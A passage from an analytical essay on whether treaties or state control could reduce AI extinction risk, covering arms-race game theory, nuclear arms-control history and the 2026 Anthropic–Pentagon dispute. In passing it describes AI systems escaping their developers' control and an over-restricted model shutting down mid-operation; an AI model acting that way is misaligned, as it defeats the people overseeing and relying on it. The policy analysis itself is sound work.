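| 25% | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 75% | 3 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 100% | 4 | 3 | 5 |

In the trust dilemma, inspection alone can be enough because it changes what each country believes about the other. If inspectors' reports raise p from 40% to 70%, holding back goes from slightly worse than racing (1.6 against 1.8) to clearly better (2.8 against 2.4). Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspection doesn't have to be perfect, especially if mutual restraint is much better than a race. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, a race 1 and restraint alone 0, so a country should hold back if it thinks the other is more than about 11% likely to do the same.

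In the prisoner's dilemma, a country gains by racing even if it is sure its rival is holding back, so reassuring it about its rival doesn't help. The treaty has to attach a penalty to racing that is larger than the gain, which is 1 here. A penalty deters only if violators expect to be caught, so inspection matters too. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty has to be larger than 2.

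The penalty could be that the other country starts racing too. This would cut the cheater's payoff from 5 to 1, so a chance of discovery above 25% would be enough to deter cheating. The penalty only works if the cheating is discovered while the other country can still catch up.

Katzke and Futerman think the real situation is a trust dilemma. They argue from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race to build superintelligence, who believe it would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it finished, and losing control of the system would be disastrous. Even a system that stayed under control would give a few people enough power to overthrow their own government. All three dangers reduce the benefit of racing.

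The size of the extinction risk matters here too. Suppose winning the race safely is worth 5, mutual restraint 4 and extinction 0, leaving out the dangers of war and a coup. A leader who thinks racing alone carries a 10% chance of extinction values it at 4.5, more than mutual restraint. Cheating on a partner who keeps the treaty stays attractive until the risk reaches 20%. At Soares's 95%, racing alone is worth only 0.25. On these invented numbers, a treaty would need penalties given Hubinger's estimate, but would depend largely on trust given one like Soares's.

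Fear of a rival can make even a cautious government race to build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't. If the government considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it will build superintelligence. So someone who believes in near-term extinction risk and doesn't trust the other side can reasonably conclude that their country should race.

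### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this reasoning in a 2019 paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn might also hold a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, just as they can rarely un-invent a technology.

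Bostrom used "default" to mean roughly the present world, where states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone opposes or solve problems that need global cooperation, and where people have widely varying motives. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world moves far enough away from this condition. He set the threshold for devastation well below extinction, at the death of 15% of the world's population or a comparable economic collapse.

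Bostrom's best-known example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from household materials. At least a few people would use one, so the only protection would be policing good enough to stop nearly all of them in advance. He described measures this might involve, including a device that everyone wears and that continuously uploads video and sound. If a technology instead gave powerful states an incentive to strike first or to race each other, protection would require effective global governance. Bostrom concluded that a world able to survive any black ball would need both this kind of policing and global governance.

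He thought it unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he didn't claim to know that it is true. He also recognised that strong policing and global governance could lead to tyranny. The hypothesis doesn't specify which technologies are black balls, so accepting it doesn't settle whether AI is one.

Treaty advocates want to act early partly because AI could become harder to control. As long as frontier AI needs huge data centres, an agreement among a few governments could control it. If a superintelligence could one day run on home computers, governments would face the household bomb problem and might need to watch everyone. Scher and colleagues say that monitoring consumer computers would be morally undesirable and might not work. They want to stop AI development before such monitoring becomes the only option.

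### States that refuse and projects that hide

In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that no government would refuse to sign if it understood that building superintelligence is suicide. They concede that a reckless state might go ahead if it saw a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, but they consider those odds far too optimistic. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, write that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to motivate governments. That may be enough to make a government want a treaty, but it could still be tempted to cheat.

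If a state remains unconvinced, Yudkowsky and Soares would rely on pressure from the great powers and, as a last resort, military force. They cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China, the countries best placed to build superintelligence, both have them. MIRI's council would have the same difficulty, because it decides unanimously and either of its first two members could apparently block a ruling against itself. A treaty between those two would depend mostly on each one's fear of what the other would do next. Katzke and Futerman think that fear could be enough, and that a treaty might never need military enforcement.

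States that sign a treaty could still run hidden projects. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, replies that the supply chain is unusually narrow. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Large data centres also draw as much power as small cities and show up on satellite images. Scher and colleagues would add whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and a search for the chips that companies already own. This is good evidence that a state would struggle to hide a frontier project like today's, but weaker evidence that it would struggle to hide small clusters, which satellites would not detect.

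Inspections could also expose military secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating often do this. Drawing on their work, Katzke and Futerman think a treaty covering all AI would fail, since military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. They are more hopeful about a treaty limited to superintelligence projects. States could keep the largest training centres separate from the computers that run their military AI, so that inspectors could visit the centres without seeing the military systems.

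### Better algorithms and little time

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that each year, reaching a given level of ability takes a third of the computing power it took the year before. They also note that a single invention, the transformer (the design behind modern language models), produced about two years' worth of this progress at once.

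By a rough calculation, 16 H100s, a cluster just small enough to escape monitoring, would need about two years at full speed to reach the treaty's banned 10²⁴ FLOP, so they aren't much of a threat today. After four more years of progress at the same rate, training a model of the same ability would take 81 times fewer operations, and those 16 chips could do it in about nine days. Regulators could lower the limits, but the limits would soon cover ordinary computers.

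Scher and colleagues respond by restricting the research itself, which they admit is controversial and normally a bad idea. They think governments could check compliance because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That was more reassuring in November 2025 than it is now. In their letter of July 2026, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, the lab employees warned that developers "could be close to automating AI research", and in September Amodei said this was already under way. If AI systems can make the discoveries, interviewing human experts is a weaker check. Scher and colleagues anticipated part of this problem, writing that once such systems exist, a treaty would have to control the use of trained models as well as the training of new ones, which would require more invasive measures.

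The politics have moved more slowly than the technology. Miotti and Wasil's 2023 timetable had most of the major AI powers signing a treaty within a year of the British summit, and none did. *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025) asked governments to agree on limits by the end of 2026. That deadline is close, and Aguirre reports that at the UN in September Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The British government has also turned down a request from more than 70 lawmakers to back a ban on superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

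MIRI replies that political will often seems absent until a crisis or near miss suddenly creates it, and that governments will then need a text ready to negotiate. It suggests working up in stages, from hotlines and advance notice of large training runs to binding limits. A ready text would save time, but a near-term danger may not leave enough time to work through the stages. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would avoid some of the delay by having states agree now to a halt that starts later, when evaluators recognise the danger. Its weak point is that they might not recognise it until after a company had trained the system. The article in TIME itself warns that a breakthrough could lead to human-level AI within a few months of training.

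Delay makes a treaty less valuable, but not worthless. Suppose the risk over ten years is 10%, spread evenly at one percentage point a year, and a treaty halves whatever risk remains when it takes effect. The treaty removes 4.5 percentage points if it takes effect after one year and 2 if it takes effect after six. Someone who expects most of the risk to fall within the first three years should expect a treaty that takes six years to remove much less.

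## What nuclear weapons show about control

Advocates of an AI treaty often cite nuclear weapons as proof that rival states can jointly control something that could kill everyone. Analysts have compared AI to dozens of things, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials, but Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks the nuclear analogy has become the dominant one. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), Guterres proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Altman suggested a version of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American power reactors. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw on nuclear history for guidance on AI.

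Some people conclude from that history that grave dangers lead to treaties, so a world that took AI seriously would be negotiating one. Others conclude that a weapon this powerful belongs to the state, so a serious government would take AI away from private companies. These claims are separate, because a treaty could bind companies that stay private, and a government could seize its AI companies without signing a treaty.

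### From the Baruch Plan to New START

American atomic bombs killed well over 100,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and after that nobody could doubt what the weapon did. Several of the works that Hatz reviewed point out that no such consensus exists about AI. But even the consensus about nuclear weapons did not produce a treaty in 1946, so agreement about a danger is not enough to produce one.

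On 14 June 1946 the American representative, Bernard Baruch, presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would control the raw materials for bombs and have a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. Under the plan, no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working, but the Soviet Union, which had none, wanted the bombs gone first. By the end of the year the plan had effectively failed. The researchers Hatz covers blame the early Cold War, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. One of the studies concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

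Control at home came much faster. President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, while diplomats were still discussing the Baruch Plan. The Act made the federal government the owner of fissionable material, put a new civilian commission in charge of the bomb programme, and made much nuclear knowledge secret. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that with AI, as with nuclear weapons, the harder and more urgent task is to govern the technology at home before aiming for international frameworks. The events of 1946 support their claim about urgency but not their claim about difficulty, because Congress had a much easier time than the diplomats.

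Congress later relaxed state ownership while the danger was growing. In 1954 it let private companies own reactors under licence, and in 1964 it let them own the fuel. Between 1946 and 1964, the American arsenal grew from nine warheads to about 30,000. Congress was responding to the commercial promise of nuclear power, and it kept the weapons in government hands.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to spread peaceful nuclear technology and to check that countries didn't divert it to weapons. It had no power over the arsenals of the United States, the Soviet Union or Britain. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, let five countries keep their nuclear weapons in return for a promise to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire any and to accept IAEA inspections.

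| Year | Event | Nuclear warheads worldwide (rounded estimates) |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Baruch Plan | 9, all American |
| 1957 | IAEA founded | 6,000 |
| 1962 | Cuban missile crisis | 29,000 |
| 1968 | NPT opens for signature | 39,000 |
| 1986 | Highest total | 70,000 |
| 2026 | New START expires | 12,000 |

The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, and in 1987 and 1991 they signed treaties to cut their arsenals. Most of the fall from 70,000 warheads came after that, when the Cold War was ending and people were less afraid of nuclear war than they had been for decades.

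New START, signed in 2010, was the last of these treaties. It capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and let each inspect the other's bases. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. By then, China's build-up had already turned a contest between two nuclear powers into one between three, as CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) describes. Acton and Panda, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power*, see a three-way arms race developing.

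### What the treaties followed

The number of nuclear warheads grew about four-thousandfold between the Baruch Plan of 1946 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. If control had followed perceived danger, the strictest international limits would have come in the late 1940s and 1950s. In 1961, no treaty limited nuclear weapons, even though American schoolchildren were practising hiding under their desks. Anyone who inferred from the lack of a treaty that the bomb was harmless, or that nobody really feared it, would have been wrong.

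Close calls did have some effect. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union nearly went to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Within a year they had set up a hotline between their leaders and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had hoped to ban all tests. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) recalls that in early 1963 they disagreed only on how many inspections each could make on the other's territory every year. The Americans wanted seven and the Soviets offered three. Inspections were needed because instruments abroad couldn't reliably tell a small underground test from an earthquake. The two governments therefore banned the tests they could detect from outside and went on testing underground.

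The Cuban missile crisis probably hastened the test ban treaty but didn't cause it alone. Negotiators had been discussing a ban since 1958, and the public was already alarmed about radioactive fallout. The arms race continued after the crisis, and the world's nuclear stockpile grew by about 10,000 warheads over the next six years.

The interests of the great powers explain the record better. The NPT required the United States and the Soviet Union to give up very little and stopped other countries from joining them as nuclear powers. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the treaty became possible only once each superpower could devastate the other and both saw a benefit in keeping the weapon from spreading. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until they share an understanding of what a stable situation would look like.

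Danger still mattered because it helped shape those interests. A superpower that its rival could destroy had a selfish reason to want restraint. Fear also widened the range of ideas that officials would discuss. Zaidi and Dafoe, in a history that Hatz summarises, find that between 1944 and 1951 governments seriously considered proposals that would normally have looked naive or extreme. An AI disaster might make governments similarly receptive, but the period of openness after Hiroshima ended without a treaty.

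An agreement modelled on the NPT would also fail to address much of the extinction risk from AI, because it would restrain most countries while leaving the United States and China free to build frontier models. It might stop a reckless latecomer, but it would do nothing to prevent a leading developer from losing control of its own system. The Baruch Plan, which would have bound the leader too, is closer to what treaty advocates want, but it failed. Its failure suggests China would be wary of a halt that froze an American lead.

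The nuclear record also gives some reasons for optimism. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today, and no country has used one in war since 1945. The treaties probably helped, along with alliances, deterrence and luck. Nobody can say how much the treaties helped, because there is only one nuclear history to study. The slow pace of treaty-making is more worrying for anyone who expects AI to become dangerous soon. The NPT opened for signature 23 years after Hiroshima, more than twice the ten years available if the risk from AI is near-term.

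### Anthropic and the Department of War

Whether a powerful technology belongs to the state became a practical question in early 2026, when the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, got into a dispute with Anthropic. The department was using Claude, but Anthropic's terms prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets with no human involved.

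Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a timeline from a later court opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave him three days to agree, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. According to an account published by the Hoover Institution, Anthropic agreed during months of talks to drop many of its other restrictions, but not those two.

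According to Amodei, the department had threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation meant for America's adversaries, and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the restrictions. He objected that the department was treating Claude as a danger to national security in the first threat and as essential to it in the second. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and said no military contractor could do any business with the company. The same day, OpenAI agreed to let the military use its models on classified systems. Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March.

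Anthropic sued, and the courts split. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She struck down a designation Hegseth had made under one law, and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the possibility that an overly restricted model could shut down and cause a military operation to fail. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions isn't the kind of risk the law covers.

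The dispute was about who sets the limits on military AI, and the government wanted fewer limits, so it's a poor example of a state taking control to prevent extinction. But it prompted several writers to argue about what would happen to private AI companies if their technology became as powerful as they expect.

### The argument from power

Ben Thompson, who writes a newsletter on technology and business, made the best-known argument in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, published in early March. He began with Amodei's remark in January that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Thompson took the comparison literally and reasoned roughly as follows:

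1. Laws and agreements matter only if someone has the power to enforce them.
2. Some capabilities are so powerful that they limit what even the United States can do. It can bomb Iran but not North Korea, which has nuclear weapons.
3. If AI becomes that powerful, a company that controls it will have a power base that could rival the US military.
4. The United States will not tolerate an independent power of this kind.
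5. So either Anthropic leaves the final decisions about how its models are used to Congress and the president, or the government destroys the company or removes Amodei.

Thompson accepted that current models are not powerful enough for this. He was arguing from where Amodei says they are heading.

According to TBPN Digest's *Ben Thompson* (2026), Thompson presents this as a description of how power works and doesn't endorse the department's conduct. His original essay is less purely descriptive. He wrote that he didn't want the government to destroy Anthropic, but also that elected officials, not an executive, should decide how such powerful technology is used. The journalist Nilay Patel called the essay "a full-throated case for fascism", whereas Gruber (2026) read it as a case against rule by corporations and complained that Congress had been absent from the affair.

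Even if Thompson's description is right, it doesn't support the direct inference. He predicts that governments will seize whatever gives someone else power, which need not be what endangers everyone. A government might take over an AI system that could never cause extinction, and ignore one that could kill everyone but gave its owner no advantage. Thompson also doesn't want heavy control for the sake of safety. In the same essay he argued that the best defence against AI will be other AI, so more widespread and open systems are safer. This seems hard to reconcile with his prediction, since a government that couldn't tolerate an independent Anthropic would be unlikely to let the public download a model of similar power.

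By late September neither of Thompson's options had come about. Anthropic had kept its two prohibitions, its chief executive and its plans to sell shares to the public, although it said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business. Thompson's answer is in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, written after the government used export controls to force two of the company's models offline in June. He said that if those models weren't powerful enough to justify such drastic action, a later one would be. That could well be true, but it means that a year in which neither option comes about can't count against his prediction.

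Thompson also had better evidence for the government's side. Anthropic had launched one of the models with hidden safeguards that would make it less useful for developing rival language models. The company soon reversed the decision, but he thought the episode had confirmed its critics' worst fears. A military that depends on a supplier's model has good reason to worry if the supplier is willing to weaken it secretly.

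### The monopoly on force

The economist Noah Smith, a friend of Amodei's, agreed with Thompson and went further in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*. He argued that a state needs a monopoly on the use of force, because if a private army could defeat it, the state could no longer make laws or protect anyone. This is why Americans can own guns but not nuclear bombs. Many people in the AI industry expect their systems to become more powerful than all nuclear weapons combined. If they are right, Smith wrote, a company that insists on full control of frontier AI is in effect asking to own nuclear weapons. He thought that AI companies could only submit to the state or try to overthrow it.

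But a monopoly on force doesn't require the state to own every weapons factory. Private companies build American fighter jets, and the government decides who may buy them. Even in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, the chemical company DuPont ran the reactors that made the plutonium. Licensing would satisfy Smith's principle as long as the state could enforce the licences. *Today's AI Threat*, from the Stanford research centre CISAC, warns that equating AI with nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. Smith's choice between submission and overthrow is a good example of that thinking.

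Smith's other argument was that members of the public would soon be able to use AI agents to do terrible things. He imagined an angry teenager getting one to design a deadly virus and order a sample from a laboratory. Society lets people own some dangerous machines, such as cars, because banning them would wreck the economy, and Smith recognised that AI agents have similar benefits. But he suspected that governments hadn't regulated them as weapons mainly because nobody had yet used them as weapons. He expected a large attack to change this.

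The two arguments call for different kinds of control. A government could take over Anthropic and still sell agents to teenagers, or it could leave Anthropic private and require it to check who its customers are. Extinction through loss of control is a third problem, which could arise inside a laboratory before any customer had used the system. From conversations with employees, Smith suspected that Anthropic's real fear was that military work would accidentally teach AI systems to be hostile to humans. If so, the company would have thought that handing control to the Department of War would raise the extinction risk.

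### Property and the rule of law

Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI policy, replied to this way of thinking in his essay *Clawed* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2 March 2026). He accepted part of the government's case. It didn't sound right to him for a private company to impose policy limits on the military, and he thought the department probably shouldn't have agreed to them. But two administrations had agreed to them, and the contract was legal. He argued that the rational response would have been to cancel it and say publicly that such terms were unacceptable.

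Ball objected to the punishment, saying that threatening Anthropic's existence over a contract dispute was "not how America should work" (TBPN Digest, *Dean Ball*, 2026). Hegseth had targeted an American firm with a power meant for companies under the influence of foreign adversaries, although the government hadn't used it against the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Ball summed up the message to every company as "do business on our terms, or we will end your business". He imagined the military asking to buy Google's worldwide search data and threatening the same designation if Google refused. He argued that private property no longer means much if a government can do that, because owners can't set their terms or walk away. He connected this to a longer decline in which presidents increasingly use whatever powers they already have instead of waiting for Congress to pass a law.

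Ball and Thompson can both be right, because Thompson was predicting what a threatened government will do and Ball was arguing about what it may properly do. Ball's argument bears more directly on whether heavy control is justified, because the case for control requires governments to have legitimate authority. His argument rules out improvised punishment, but not all heavy control. If Congress passed a licensing law that applied equally to every company and allowed appeals to the courts, the law would avoid most of his complaints.

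The court rulings so far have left the law fairly close to Ball's position. The military can keep Claude out of its own systems, but the government can't bar its contractors from all business with Anthropic. The main difference is that the appeals court allowed the military to use the designation, while Ball wanted it to just cancel the contract.

### Ownership and safety

If Thompson and Smith are right that the state will eventually take over the most powerful AI, the risk of extinction would fall only if the state were more careful than the companies, or if ending their competition slowed the work. The nuclear record gives reason to doubt that the state would be more careful. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer later concluded that one simple switch had prevented one of them from exploding. The commission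 that Congress created in 1946 ended up both promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety, and Congress abolished it in 1974 largely because of that conflict of interest.

State ownership also tends to bring secrecy. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose history Hatz summarises, argue that secrecy can badly damage an organisation's ability to deliberate and undermine the trust that cooperation needs. It may also fail to stop rivals from getting the ideas. Hatz describes a study by Ord of Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, which concludes that even with the same security as that project, the key ideas behind an advanced AI would leak at a similar rate, leaving the leading project little time for safety work.

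A single national project would at least stop American companies from racing each other. That could be a real benefit. Hatz reports that in models of technology races, closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. But the United States and China would still be closely matched, and each might fear a rival government's project more than a rival company's.

Government ownership wouldn't spread decisions about AI among more people. Gibbons points out that the American president alone can order the launch of nuclear weapons, and that the heads of AI companies similarly decide on their own to release models that could eventually harm millions. Most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority, and members of Congress have proposed limiting it. Moving the decision about superintelligence from Amodei or Altman to the president would make it more democratic, because voters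 choose the president, but one person would still make it.

### Where AI differs from the bomb

Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison is useful even when it shows that a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI, though critics often dismiss it by listing differences between the two. Some differences weaken the case for control by making control more burdensome, less effective or harder to enforce. Others leave the case about as strong but mean that control would have to take another form.

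Private companies build frontier AI, while governments directed the development of nuclear weapons from early on. This difference mostly changes the form of control. Under nuclear treaties, governments agree to restrain themselves, whereas an AI treaty would require them to restrain companies, as they already do with drug makers and airlines. This is easier in one respect, because a government that has never owned a superintelligence doesn't have to give one up. But the companies can lobby, and their investors expect a return, which makes strict laws harder to pass.

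Civilian use is a much more serious problem for the case. Banning a private market in warheads would deprive hardly anyone of a benefit, but AI is useful in almost every kind of work. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* makes this one of its main objections, calling the nuclear analogy conceptually flawed as a basis for policy because AI is a general-purpose technology. In the earlier test, civilian use raises C, the cost of control, by an amount that depends on the measure. A limit on more capable models would let people keep using today's systems, and they would lose only the benefits of future ones, though these could be enormous, particularly in medicine.

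Nuclear technology has civilian uses too, but they are easier to separate from military ones. Power stations typically use uranium in which up to 5% is the type that sustains a chain reaction, while bombs usually need about 90%, and inspectors can measure the difference. Nobody has found a comparable figure that distinguishes a model that could help cure cancer from one that could escape control, and a single model may be able to do both.

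AI models are also easier to copy than nuclear weapons. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts nuclear fission, which needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, with AI models, which spread cheaply once someone releases their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied, whereas a country can take back a stolen warhead if it finds it. Gibbons writes that the harm from a released model comes later, when people use it maliciously and at scale. She quotes a *Foreign Affairs* essay's claim that the nuclear world has "no comparable analog" to releasing such a capability to the public.

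Copying makes control after release much less effective. This weakens the case for any policy that waits for a dangerous model to appear, and strengthens the case for controlling training, security and release. Anyone who thinks AI spreads easily should therefore want governments to act earlier, unless they think the spread is already unstoppable. The *Foreign Affairs* point is mainly about misuse. It is less relevant to a system that escapes from the company that built it, which could happen without any release.

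Inspectors would also have less to measure with AI than with nuclear weapons. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount a country needs to make a bomb, and inspectors can weigh plutonium, seal the containers and detect its radiation. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent for AI. Hatz describes Sastry and colleagues' argument that chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms because they are physical objects made by few companies. But Sastry and colleagues also recognised that chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive, and that counting chips doesn't help control a trained model that has already leaked.

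The chip count also becomes less informative over time. Physics sets a minimum for the plutonium a bomb needs, however good the design. No known law sets a similar minimum for AI, and better algorithms have steadily reduced the computing power that a given ability requires. This weakens the case for long-lasting treaties more than the case for control over the next few years, while frontier models still need large data centres. Baker, in another study in Hatz's review, is fairly optimistic that governments could reduce the problem to a level that nuclear inspectors have managed before, if they concentrate on chips and develop the methods in advance. Otherwise, as the 1963 test ban suggests, governments would probably ban whatever they could detect and carry on with the rest.

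Finally, a nuclear war would probably begin with someone's decision to launch, even if a false alarm prompted it. Many people who fear extinction from AI worry about an accident, in which a company builds a system it expects to control and then can't. Deterrence works on leaders who fear retaliation. There's little reason to expect it to work on a machine, but it could still work on the governments that build one. Hatz describes a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues in which states would threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects to deter one another from seeking dominance.

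The risk of accidents doesn't weaken the case for control, and it may strengthen the case for a treaty. Giving up nuclear weapons is a sacrifice because they threaten a country's enemies and may protect it from attack. But a government that agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that nobody could control superintelligence would lose nothing by forgoing it.

Accidents call for a different nuclear precedent, the regulation of reactors. Regulators make operators show in advance that their plants are acceptably safe, and some of the researchers in Hatz's review want AI developers to meet the same standard. Hatz found that researchers in this part of the literature were quite optimistic that countries could build on proven methods. Such licensing would still be heavy state control, but one country could introduce it without waiting for a treaty, and the companies could remain private. Like any national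 law, it wouldn't stop a less careful country from causing an accident.

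## Accepting the risk and rejecting heavy state control

Some people think AI might well kill everyone and still oppose licences, state ownership and bans. To be consistent, they have to deny one of the other premises of the direct inference: that control would lower the risk, that no milder measure would do as well, that the drawbacks are acceptable, or that governments can impose the control in time and have the authority to do so. Several of the best arguments against these premises come from writers who doubt that AI will cause extinction. Someone who fears extinction can use these arguments, but those writers aren't examples of people who accept the risk and reject the control.

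### The danger of state power

The economist Bryan Caplan's chapter "The Totalitarian Threat" gives a reason to think heavy state control would do unacceptable harm. In a passage he quoted on Econlib in 2008, Caplan put a 5% chance on a totalitarian world government emerging within the next thousand years and lasting for a thousand years or more. He feared that exaggerated worries about doomsday would become the excuse for creating a world government, which would then turn totalitarian.

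An earlier excerpt on Econlib (2005) explains why he thought a single world government would be so dangerous. A totalitarian regime lasts only if it can keep finding suitable successors. While free countries exist, the regime must either expose its future leaders to them, which demoralises those leaders, or fall dangerously behind. A world government would have no free rivals to keep up with.

Caplan himself doesn't accept the AI risk. He wrote in 2008 that of all the dangers in the book containing his chapter, including AI, only nuclear war gave him pause. His 5% also covers a thousand years, so it averages 0.05% per decade, about a two-hundredth of Hubinger's figure for extinction by AI. But the average understates his worry about treaties, because he thought moves towards world government would make totalitarianism more likely.

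AI could also remove some of the checks that brought down past dictatorships. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that a government depends on police and soldiers, who can refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrow it. If AI systems replace them, a ruler no longer needs their consent, and the same systems might predict and stop protests before they grow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that automated armies could make coups more likely, and that in the extreme case one person could end up with almost all the power in the world.

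The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applied this kind of worry to AI safety laws in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, March 2026), released during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. He argued that terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "autonomy risk" are so vague that a law built on them would hand "a fully loaded bazooka" to a future leader who wanted more power. A government could call a model manipulative because it told users that tariffs were a mistake, or an autonomy risk because it refused to help with mass surveillance. Patel noted that the Pentagon had already threatened Anthropic with two laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, and he expected a law written for AI to be easier to abuse.

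He also thinks a shortage of people to look at the data is the main limit on surveillance in the United States. He estimates that AI could monitor all 100 million of the country's security cameras for about $30 billion, checking a frame from each every ten seconds, and that the price of a given AI ability falls tenfold every year.

Patel takes the dangers of AI seriously, though he doesn't give a probability of extinction. He calls the development of superintelligence terrifying and accepts that coordination could reduce some of the risk, since safety measures cost companies money and achieve little unless the whole industry adopts them. But he doesn't know how to design a regulator that a government wouldn't be tempted to misuse. He would prefer laws against specific destructive uses, such as cyberattacks, and laws limiting what the government itself may do with AI. He compares this to industrialisation,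 when free societies banned particular weapons without taking control of every factory.

Regulating uses would not stop an AI system from escaping its developer before anyone had used it. Patel's alternative deals with criminals and governments much better than with loss of control. He is also reassured that many companies may compete, and says he would not want a private company in charge if it alone could build robot armies. But competition drives the race that Coxon and others fear, so it could raise the risk of extinction while making tyranny less likely.

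Licensing also gives a government much less power than ownership does. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks for himself, observes that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any. An AI regulator could likewise stop a dangerous project without commanding a superintelligence of its own. This addresses the fear of automated armies better than it addresses Patel's worry about the power to stop projects. To meet his objection, a licensing law would have to define the forbidden capabilities narrowly and let companies challenge decisions in court.

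Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Anthropic and the Pentagon*, would respond to abuses with new legal restrictions on military uses of AI and stronger protections around government procurement. Amodei, quoted in the newsletter essay *Taxi Driver*, thinks that people who equate regulation with concentrated power underrate "the decentralizing power of objective and fair institutional processes". The essay adds that the United States treats guns as too dangerous either to centralise or to distribute freely, so there is plenty of room for policy between the extremes. However, courts and procurement rules constrain a government only as far as it is willing to obey them, and they would be weakest under the kind of leader Patel has in mind.

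Leaving companies alone carries a risk of tyranny too. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical company executive who, with a few trusted researchers, gets unrestricted access to the firm's newest system and begins using it to gather power. Unlike a traditional coup, this would need only a handful of conspirators. In *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, Hughes (2008) told people worried about the risks of government that anarchy has risks as well. The relevant drawback of control is therefore how much more likely it makes a lasting dictatorship than government inaction would.

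Drawbacks of control such as delayed medicines look trivial to someone who counts all future generations, but a permanent dictatorship doesn't, because it would ruin those generations' lives too. Suppose such a dictatorship would be half as bad as extinction. Ana, who expects control to cut the extinction risk by 7 percentage points, should oppose control if it raises the chance of permanent dictatorship by more than 14 points. Carla, who expects a cut of half a point, should oppose it if the chance rises by more than one point. Placing a higher value on the future doesn't change either threshold.

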